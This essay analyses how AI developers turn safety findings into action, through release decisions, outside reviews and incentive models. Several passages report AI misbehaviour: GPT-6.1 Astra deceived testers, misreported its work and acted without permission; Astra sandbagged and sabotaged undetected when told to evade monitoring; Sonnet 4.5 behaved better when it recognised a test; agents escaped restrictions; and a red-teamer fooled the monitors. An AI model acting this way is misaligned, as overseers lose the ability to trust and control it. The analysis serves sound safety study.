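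AI developers have customers, regulators and possible lawsuits to consider when they write incident reports, and this can affect small choices of wording. In its summary of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI writes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which implies that staff made a mistake. In the technical report it writes that they "could have", which doesn't imply a mistake.

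Outside investigators have checked only part of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the agents and took no payment from OpenAI. But Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned remedies. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their work supports the account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but only OpenAI has described who received each alert and what they decided. Its report of the 27 June advice is probably accurate, because the company had little reason to invent something so embarrassing. It is much harder to know whether OpenAI left out other warnings.

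## Release decisions, risk reports and outside reviews

Developers also publish accounts of findings that changed what they released. These cases can help identify what an organisation had in place when a test result led to action. Most of the accounts appear in system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Some developers write longer reports on particular risks or let outsiders examine how they work.

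### Safeguards that were ready before the result

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had given any earlier model, although it had not established that the model needed them. The protections belong to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what Anthropic will do as its models become more dangerous. One threshold in the policy was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

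The evaluations did not show that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy required the higher standard for any model that reached the threshold, and also for any model that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.

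Such a rule makes sense when the possible harm is much larger than the cost of preventing it. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, h the harm that the protections would avert if it is, and c their cost. The protections are worth having when p × h > c, or p > c/h. If the harm is 50 times the cost, they are worth having at any probability above 2%. A company that added them only when it thought the model was more likely than not to be over the threshold would leave the model unprotected at probabilities between 2% and 50%, where evaluation results are least clear.

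Anthropic had also made it easier to act on the Opus 4 results by preparing early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold to go without ASL-3, but it had improved on some weapons-related tasks, so after its release the company began preparing protections for its next, most advanced model. It built classifiers, separate models that read what users type and what Claude answers, and block a narrow class of information about biological weapons. Before launching Opus 4, it paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks that got past the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including a rule that two people must authorise access to it. Without this work, the company would have had to choose between a long delay and a release without the protections.

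The Opus 4 evaluations may have mattered less than this account first suggests. Anthropic writes that it had decided to protect its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the protections were necessary. It was therefore probably the earlier finding, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that changed its plans. Claude Sonnet 4 provides some evidence that the later tests mattered too. Anthropic released this smaller model at the same time and under the same policy, but its test results did not approach the threshold and it was released without ASL-3. However, the plan had only ever covered the most advanced model, so the test results may not explain the difference in protections.

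Once the classifiers were running, they could block an answer without anyone's approval, like the automatic filters in the layered model. But staff still had to find new jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers against them, which Anthropic aimed to do within days to weeks. They also had to decide which trusted users to exempt.

### Evaluation awareness

A policy that responds to test results is only as reliable as those results. A model has evaluation awareness if it can tell that it is being tested, and a model that behaves better in tests than elsewhere will make a developer too confident. Suppose a model is honest 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its dishonesty rate will be 2.8% in the evaluation but 10% with users. Running more tests would measure the 2.8% more precisely but would not bring the estimate closer to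 10%.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on alignment tests, but its September 2025 system card reported that the model voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. That figure leaves out unspoken suspicions. To find out how much these mattered, Anthropic's researchers used interpretability to identify patterns in the model's internal computations that were associated with recognising a scenario as fake. They then weakened those patterns and ran the tests again. Misbehaviour increased in some settings, so part of the model's good behaviour did depend on noticing the test.

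Researchers must interpret such an experiment carefully, because interfering with a model's internals can make it behave worse for reasons unrelated to awareness. They can check for this by weakening unrelated patterns by the same amount and comparing the results. The work requires access to the model's internals and people who know how to use it, two of the candidate complements from the coding-assistant example. Here, interpretability complemented the behavioural tests by helping staff judge how far to trust a good score. Anthropic still released the model and called it its best-aligned frontier model, so the check changed how the company interpreted its tests but had no visible effect on its actions.

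Later system cards also address the possibility that a model hides what it is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on capability tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI notes that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It concludes that auditors need methods that do not depend on reading the model's reasoning.

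The evidence that Astra is better aligned includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, objects that counts from everyday tasks cannot support broad claims about a model's alignment, and makes the same criticism of Anthropic. The objection is fair for rare, high-stakes situations, which may not arise at all in 54,000 ordinary tasks. The flag counts are still useful to a company that wants to know how the model will behave on similar coding work.

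On 22 September, 19 days after the release, OpenAI (2026) noted in the system card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and it added Astra's results on the new versions.

### OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, classes a dangerous capability as High or, above that, Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. No OpenAI model had reached this level before Astra.

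OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. As with ASL-3, the inability to rule out a risk was enough to trigger action. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing work on a model because of its hacking ability.

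After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting its stricter security standards caused great cost and delay to its research. It attributes the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it the evaluation alone would have caused.

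To confirm the rating, OpenAI needed a benchmark and people who could build a second test and judge the model's attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. But OpenAI could not interpret that score by itself, because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training. Staff therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also had the model attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both, broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and, in the operating system, went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

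On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra widely but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to give defensive users access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The public version has several layers of protection, including classifiers around the model. On OpenAI's set of hacking-related jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The classifiers still need to catch the remaining 8.5%.

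This option between full release and no release may have been as important as the threshold. A manager who can only ship a model or cancel it has a strong reason to dispute an alarming result, but loses much less by accepting it if most users can still have a restricted version. OpenAI used the option again in November with GPT-6 Cyber. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it also rated that model Critical and released it only to selected customers who do authorised security work. The second decision makes the approach look more like a rule, although vetted security professionals are the natural customers for GPT-6 Cyber anyway, since it is a tool for finding and exploiting security flaws.

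### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave up more in its decision about Astra's successor, which concerned the model's behaviour rather than how dangerous its skills were. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had deceived more than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes by misreporting what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

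These faults closely resemble the coding assistant's false reports in the invented example, and they were discovered at about the same point before a release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy, an improvement that customers would notice. But she told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI cancelled the release shortly before its developer conference, where it had previously shown new products.

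It is harder to establish which complement was present here than for ASL-3. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI had committed to blocking launches over deception and unreliability, and that commitment would require the cancellation. But Jain spoke of a bar without giving a number, and OpenAI has not said who made the decision. A written rule may have forced it. Executives may also have used their own judgement. That month, OpenAI had paused training after another agent escaped its restrictions, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly endorsed a slower pace of development. If the decision depended on those circumstances, the company cannot count on them next time.

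The cancellation delayed the product line only briefly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, nearly two months later. A developer that releases models this often can reject one more easily than a developer that releases one a year, because customers wait less time for the replacement.

OpenAI has since described a more formal process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, which covers the period from training to release. Staff must now make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe enough to proceed, and OpenAI accepts that this slows releases. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop further model output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not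 depend on each job having a working off switch. It should remove much of the delay that followed the September escape, if somebody with the authority gives the order promptly.

### Anthropic changes the rule

In all these cases the developer had a rule, or at least a standard, that connected a finding to a response. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy behind its ASL-3 decision and weakened that connection. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on regular Risk Reports.

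Anthropic's main reason was competition. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the others take the lead, and the least careful of them may end up determining how fast AI advances. The developer that paused would then lose its influence over the industry, and the public would face the same dangerous capabilities a little later, from a developer with weaker safeguards.

The case against the change is that it made Anthropic's tools less useful for reducing risk. Its staff could still run the same evaluations and reach the same conclusions, but finding the safeguards inadequate was no longer enough to oblige the company to stop. Suppose that its safeguards are inadequate for ten models in every 100, and that it has a significant lead in two of those ten cases. The old rule would require ten pauses and the new one two. If pausing were the only possible response, each correct finding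 would be worth, on average, a fifth as much as before. The company would also be judging in its own favour whether its safeguards were good enough and whether its lead was significant.

Staff can also strengthen safeguards or restrict access while work continues, so the real loss is smaller than four-fifths. A pledge that the company would have broken under pressure was also worth less than it appeared. Critics had doubted these promises well before the rewrite. When Opus 4 came out in May 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that such policies were voluntary, because the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models. Still, breaking a public promise is embarrassing, and employees who want a pause can appeal to the promise until the company deletes it.

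Anthropic's later actions fit neither a simple defence nor a simple criticism. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. By the end of the month it had disclosed that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks, so it could still stop work without the old pledge. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. His call is consistent with the argument that a pause helps only when rivals join in, but it does not show what Anthropic would do if a test revealed serious danger and rivals refused to join.

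Whether the rewrite increased risk depends mostly on what competitors would have done during a pause, which evidence from inside Anthropic can't show. The rewrite made the company's response to its own tests less predictable, but it also gave outside reviewers more to read. METR (2026) lists reviews of the sections on automated research in the February and August Risk Reports, and a review of the August section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Reviewers can tell the public that a company has misjudged a risk, but they can't make it pause.

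### METR looks inside four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the most detailed outside account of developers' practice so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also shared confidential information about what those models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them. METR ran its own tests and drew on system cards, past incidents and experiments. It sorted the evidence by whether agents had the means and motive to start a rogue deployment, and the opportunity given the safeguards. METR then wrote a private report for each company,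 agreed with the company which confidential facts it could publish, and wrote the public version.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and defeated the monitors with modest effort. But if Anthropic had monitored the researcher's notes the way it monitors a model's reasoning, it would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A review of the weak monitors alone would therefore have exaggerated the danger from models that still think in readable text.

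METR did not tie this assessment to a particular release. Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them to the public, so a test just before release can miss months of risk. An assessment halfway through development also gives staff more time to fix what it finds, just as Facebook's developers fixed more bugs when warnings came early. The disadvantage is that the assessment does not feed into a specific decision. A release committee that must read an evaluation has to decide whether to release the model, whereas a company can accept METR's findings without acting on them.

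The process also relied on the companies' goodwill. Any company could have left without the public finding out at any time before it approved the release of its confidential information. Companies could also remove confidential information from the public version, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither fully defensible nor central to the assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The companies did, however, give up the important power to approve the report as a whole.

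The missing comparisons are a serious loss for research on complements. METR saw how four companies used and oversaw similar tools, which is the kind of variation a performance test needs, but its readers cannot learn which company handled alerts better or what that company did differently. Four companies are too few for statistics but enough for detailed case studies, and the private reports may already contain the material.

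Outside reviewers have since gained deeper access to the companies' systems. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for resolving disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Clear rules on these points could prevent a repeat of the pilot's silent exits and negotiated omissions.

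Reviewers who get more access also need better security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems. The key worked only for models that were already public, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator working inside a developer's offices would be a more attractive target.

### Grades and duties

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compares more companies but sees much less of each. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six categories. The table gives the July 2026 grades overall, for risk assessment (which covers model testing), and for governance and accountability.

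| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Developers with better grades for testing also tend to have better grades for governance. The correlation between the two is about 0.9 when the letter grades are converted to numbers on the index's own scale. This supports only the weakest claim about complements, that tools and practices tend to occur together. Large, wealthy developers may have more of both, and a reviewer who admires a company's testing may grade its governance generously.

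Both grades also depend on how much a company discloses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that reviewers worked largely from public material and a survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. Those four companies received six of the eight Fs in the two categories. They may have poor practices or adequate ones they do not describe, and a reviewer would give a low grade either way. Differences among the top three are more informative because all of them answered. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment for its broader set of evaluations and varied outside testing, but gives Anthropic the best grade for governance.

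The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for some of these complements, including adequate resources and a division of responsibility for serious risks into four roles. A supervisory body, such as a board committee, oversees how the company manages these risks. Particular executives are responsible for managing them. Another executive, who does not run research or product development, supports and monitors that work. In the fourth role, assurance, internal or external auditors check that the rest is functioning.

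This arrangement makes clear who decided to release a model, which is often missing from developers' accounts. If OpenAI had described its decision about GPT-4o in these terms, outsiders would know which executive was responsible for the risk and whether anyone independent of the product had reviewed the launch. A regulator can ask for an organisation chart or count the people who work on risk, but the code's duty to promote a healthy risk culture is harder to enforce, because a company can run an annual survey about speaking up without making it any safer to do so. The anonymous surveys that the code suggests would be more useful if regulators could compare the answers with the company's record of what staff had reported and what happened next.

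### The release that nobody sees

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a developer had released a model without acting on the finding. Suppose that an unprotected Opus 4 would have had a one in 1,000 chance of enabling a biological attack in its first year. The ASL-3 protections would have been well justified if they removed most of that risk, yet 999 times out of 1,000 there would have been no attack even without them. The absence of an attack is therefore very weak evidence that the protections worked. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have been more frequent and easier to count, but nobody could count them in use because users never received the model.

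It is also unclear what a company would have decided without the test. Anthropic had planned ASL-3 before it had the final results for Opus 4, and OpenAI might have restricted Astra's hacking abilities for commercial or political reasons. A company that has already decided can still present its evaluations as the reason.

Selective publication makes this harder. Developers like to describe a release they delayed for safety, but they have little reason to describe one that went ahead over a tester's objection. Release documents therefore make organisations look better than they are, while incident reports make them look worse. Even the record of favourable cases may be incomplete. The public learned of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper report, which OpenAI then confirmed, and other developers may have dropped models without anyone outside noticing.

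Before the final evaluations begin, a developer could give an outside assessor its release plan, including the date, intended users and safeguards. After the decision, the assessor could compare the plan with what the company did, then publish how often the two differed and which findings came between the plan and the decision. This would show how often plans change after testing, and whether that happens more at developers with written thresholds, but not how much harm the changes prevented.

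## Where safety work on models differs from business technology

Firms that bought computers in the 1990s often needed skilled staff and new ways of working to profit from them. Kroll and colleagues give the best case for expecting the same of AI, because they reject the idea that AI is too new for older safety lessons to apply. Traditional machines also behave in ways their makers don't expect. On one space shuttle mission, a crack turned an electronic part in a sensor circuit into a different kind of part, and the shuttle's control modules then registered different sensor readings. In their view, unexpected behaviour only shows that people understand a complex system poorly.

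There is good reason not to start safety work from scratch, but AI models differ from business computers in ways that affect who needs organisational complements, who pays for them and how long they stay useful.

### Remedies that travel with the model

When a thousand firms bought computers, each had to reorganise. A fix trained into a model spreads far more easily. If a developer retrains the coding assistant to stop giving false reports, every customer gets the improvement with the next version, without having to learn anything. Monitoring alerts, by contrast, need a response each time. If 1,000 customers each receive 20 alerts a week, people have to respond 20,000 times a week for as long as the product is in use.

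The developer still needs the organisational complements for finding and fixing the fault. Portability moves this work from a thousand organisations to one, which probably has the resources to do it better, but one badly run organisation can also pass a fault on to everybody. Both the sycophantic GPT-4o update and its reversal reached ChatGPT's users without any effort by them.

Ordinary software fixes are portable too, and companies have long sent them out automatically. Kroll and colleagues mention a badly formatted update to a security program that crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Models therefore differ more from the office computers of the 1990s than from today's online software. Unlike an ordinary software fix, though, retraining changes a huge number of values inside the model at once, and nobody can read through them to check that unrelated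 behaviour has stayed the same.

A component that is safe in one product may be unsafe in another. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker aircraft was enough evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, includes this imperfect portability in a mathematical model of one AI provider and several competing deployers. If the provider trains its model on n safety examples and a deployer adds k of its own, the deployer's effective number of examples is

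k + (n + 1)^ρ,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and describes how well the provider's work transfers to the deployer's task. With ρ at 0.5 (an invented value), 9,999 examples from the provider are worth only 100 of the deployer's own, although they help every other deployer too.

The model also predicts that the provider's and deployer's training efforts are substitutes, so the deployer does less when the provider does more. Suppose a deployer's profit is highest with 300 effective examples in total. If the provider's work is equivalent to 100 examples, the deployer adds 200. If the provider's work becomes equivalent to 200, the deployer adds only 100, and users are no safer. Safety improves only once the provider's work is equivalent to more than 300. The model covers everyday faults such as toxic language or bad advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

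### What the developer and the deployer each need

The table lists the main complements for five kinds of safety tool.

| Tool | At the developer | At the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Tests that reveal the fault, staff who can interpret it, computing power, authority to retrain | Almost nothing if the model stays unchanged, but a fresh test after any further training |
| Input filters | Staff who set the sensitivity, look for ways around the filter and update it | A decision to keep the filter on, and a way to handle harmless requests that it blocks |
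| Evaluations | Access to the right version, skilled staff, time, a threshold, authority to delay release | Tests of its own use, and authority to reject the model or change the product |
| Interpretability | Access to the model's internals, specialists, a decision that an explanation could change | Usually not available, but the same specialists if it holds the model's weights |
| Monitoring | Staff on call, clear severity levels, authority to stop a run | Staff who know what normal use looks like, and authority to switch the system off |

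Safety training and filters need human effort mostly from the developer and mostly before a user types anything. A small firm with no safety staff would therefore probably gain more from a model with good safety training than from a monitoring product whose alerts nobody has time to read. A large bank might gain from both.

Nobody has measured how much each complement in the table contributes. The entries for interpretability are particularly uncertain because the experiments with autoencoders had mixed results.

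### What deployers can undo

A safety fix helps users only as long as it stays in the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to do what the developer trained it to refuse.

Deployers can also damage a model's safety training by accident. Many of them fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples from their own work. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), earlier studies found that fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety. Software that screens training data for toxic content cannot prevent this, because the examples contain nothing toxic. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same problem in two older and fairly small models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. More attacks succeeded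 after the models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, on judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, or on computer code. These results don't show how much safety newer and larger models lose.

Customers have always adapted business software and sometimes broken it, but a firm that changes its invoice layout doesn't expect to disable the password check. When a firm fine-tunes a model to answer questions about invoices, the training can also change how the model responds to requests for help with a crime, and the firm has just as little reason to expect this.

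*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a method for finding the training examples responsible for a model's harmful answers. A gradient is the direction in which an example would push the model's weights during training. The method compares the gradients of the training examples with those of the harmful answers. In one test, the models had learned to misbehave in unrelated ways after training on insecure code. Given one insecure and one secure example chosen at random, the method at best ranked the insecure one as more suspicious 86.5% of the time. Somebody still has to notice the harmful answers first, because the method needs them for the comparison.

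Other researchers change the fine-tuning itself. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the loss of safety as a kind of forgetting and adapts methods that help models keep old skills while learning new ones. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) proposes a defence against harmful training data, whether deployers use it by mistake or an attacker supplies it. Both could help safety training survive fine-tuning, but only if deployers know about the problem and use the fix.

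Developers can also try to make their remedies harder to undo. In 2025, O'Brien and others removed text about biological hazards from the data used for a model's initial training. This made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later as methods applied after initial training did. The deployer needs no complement for this, but the developer must decide what to remove before it has a model to test.

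### Effects that cascade along the supply chain

Deployers change a model's behaviour, even when they leave its weights alone, by adding instructions, databases, filters and other companies' software. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" for the way these components affect one another along the supply chain.

In one example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late, and another company's software classifies all this as a mental-health crisis. The chatbot's server passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply, and the company files a formal report. A remark about a stressful week has become a serious workplace case, but testing the language model alone would not have revealed the problem,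 because the model only followed the plan it received.

Testing every component separately could also miss harmful effects that appear in only a few combinations of settings. A product with five components, each with four possible settings, has 1,024 combinations, but separate tests cover only the 20 individual settings. AI agents make testing harder because they can choose tools while they work, so a combination may not exist until somebody uses the product.

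Neumann and Singh argue that existing audits leave a gap between the model and the finished product. Audits of the model don't cover what deployers add. Audits of the product may reveal a harmful result but usually not which component caused it, because each company can see and change only its own part. In the chain model from complementarity theory, escalation therefore often has to cross from one company to another. The deployer may see the harm first, but only the developer can retrain the model. Even a deployer with excellent staff and clear decision rights still needs records of what each component did, a contact at the developer and preferably a contract specifying who must fix what.

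Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often cascades cause harm. They also want audits of whole systems to complement model tests. If a model readily explains how to make a weapon, testing the model alone is enough to find out. A deployer can sometimes limit the damage without knowing the cause, for example by requiring a person to approve every formal report.

### Gains that rivals share

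The resource-based view explains why a firm might want resources that its rivals cannot copy. Safety work differs because part of the benefit goes to people outside the firm, and the total benefit rises when rivals copy a good practice. A serious accident at one developer could hurt the public and expose every other developer to distrust or costly regulation.

Let c be the cost of a complement, such as a team that can respond to alerts at any hour. Let b be the benefit to each developer when one of them has such a team, N the number of developers, and g the benefit to everyone else. A developer that considers only its own interests pays for the team if b > c. The team is worth having for society if Nb + g > c. There is underinvestment whenever

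b < c < Nb + g.

Suppose each of three developers can set up a team for $30 million a year. Each team would save every developer $20 million in losses and bring the public $30 million in benefits, for a total of $90 million. A developer acting alone would spend $30 million to gain $20 million, so it would not set one up. If all three did so, each would spend $30 million and gain $60 million, because it would also benefit from the other two teams. A rule requiring all three to set up teams would leave each better off, even without counting the public's gain.

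Copying would destroy a competitive advantage, but here it can make the first developer's investment worthwhile. Suppose most of that developer's cost comes from working out how to run the team, and rivals can copy the procedure for $5 million each. Both rivals copy it, because each gains another $20 million by doing so. The first developer has then spent $30 million and gained $60 million. If the procedure depends on tacit knowledge and copying costs $25 million, the rivals do not copy it and the first developer loses $10 million.

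Even cheap copying may leave every developer waiting for another to start, because the one that goes first ends up $30 million ahead, while one that waits and copies ends up $55 million ahead.

Other sources describe similar incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects too little exploratory safety research because the costs come first and much of the benefit goes to others. It suggests that requiring AI companies to buy insurance from a mutual insurer they own together could effectively force them to fund safety research jointly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues for direct collaboration on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom.

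The argument is weaker for faults that customers notice. In Tsoy's model, competition generally makes deployers spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, since a deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The provider may still spend too little on safety training. The deployers would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its own fee, so the provider does not receive the full value of its work. Underinvestment is therefore more likely for rare disasters that mainly hurt outsiders than for a chatbot that gives bad advice about cancelling a holiday.

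Developers also compete to be first, which the example above leaves out. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that share the risk of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. When they race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. Averaging two methods of calculation, Gan attributes about 65% of this difference in risk to competition for the prize, and the rest to each developer ignoring the risk it imposes on the others.

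These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example. If the starting risk is 25% instead, competition accounts for only 44% of the difference. But the model shows why complements alone might not be enough. If every developer in this scenario raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety research from 5% to 25% but keeps racing, the risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%, a much smaller reduction than extra time brings.

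### Disasters that do not happen

Companies calculate their profit every quarter, so if a new sales system fails, managers will probably see it in the accounts within a year or two. When an AI developer prevents a catastrophe, there is no visible event to record, so the developer learns slowly which of its practices helped.

Suppose a practice halves the yearly chance of a serious accident at a developer from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference from accidents alone, researchers would need about 2,300 years of records from developers with the practice and the same from developers without it. With six developers in each group, that would take about 385 years.

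A developer without the practice still has an 82% chance of going ten years without a serious accident, and its managers may wrongly conclude that they never needed it. Kroll and colleagues describe how staff come to accept a faulty condition as normal when it has no immediate consequences, as happened at NASA before the Challenger disaster.

Safety work does differ from business computing, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. The returns to computers were also hard to measure, partly because of the J-curve, in which output falls before it rises. Developers can also study near misses instead of disasters. If each of the same 12 developers normally had 20 near misses a year and the practice halved that number, researchers would expect about 120 among the six developers without the practice and 60 among the six with it, a clear difference after one year. Aviation and medicine have systems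 that protect people who report near misses.

Counting near misses works only if they have the same causes as disasters and if staff report them equally well everywhere. A developer that encourages reporting may record more near misses than one where staff stay quiet, so the safer company could look worse. Drills partly avoid this problem. Engineers who run large online services sometimes cause failures on purpose to practise recovering from them, a method called chaos engineering. A developer could similarly stage a harmless imitation of an agent escaping its limits and measure how quickly staff stop it.

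### Models that change within months

Firms took years to reorganise around computers, but developers now replace models within months. If staff need three months to learn how to interpret a particular model's odd behaviour, they can use that knowledge for nine months when the developer replaces the model every 12 months, but for only one month when it does so every four.

Fast replacement should therefore make developers favour complements that do not depend on a particular model. An on-call rota or a rule about who can stop a training run remains useful when the model changes, but familiarity with one model's quirks remains useful only if its successor shares them. In Gan's analysis, which assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If much of that knowledge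 applies only to old models, the benefit of taking more time will be smaller than Gan calculates.

Hiring more people may not solve the problem quickly. Kroll and colleagues cite a classic software engineering finding that adding programmers to a project often slows it down, because a larger team needs more coordination. As an earlier example of pressure to hurry, they describe the loss of the submarine USS Scorpion after the US Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner.

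Frequent releases do make it easier to learn from organisational changes. A developer that releases six models a year can try a new escalation process on three of them and compare the results, whereas a firm could reorganise around computers only once or twice in a decade.

AI models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Ordinary software does this only if somebody programs it to, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that recognised emissions tests, but evaluation awareness can appear in a model without anyone intending it. An old test may therefore lose its value even if the staff and procedures around it are excellent, so a developer needs people who keep inventing realistic tests. Rivals can safely copy each other's escalation procedures, but the case for sharing tests is weaker because a published test may end up in the next model's training data.

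### Replacing skilled staff

Business computers made skilled staff more valuable because people had to interpret the information. AI investigators can do some of this interpretation. They can read thousands of transcripts and propose causes for a strange result, and the experiments with automated alignment researchers suggest that they can also repair some well-understood faults. AI could then partly replace skilled human investigators, which would help developers that cannot hire enough people.

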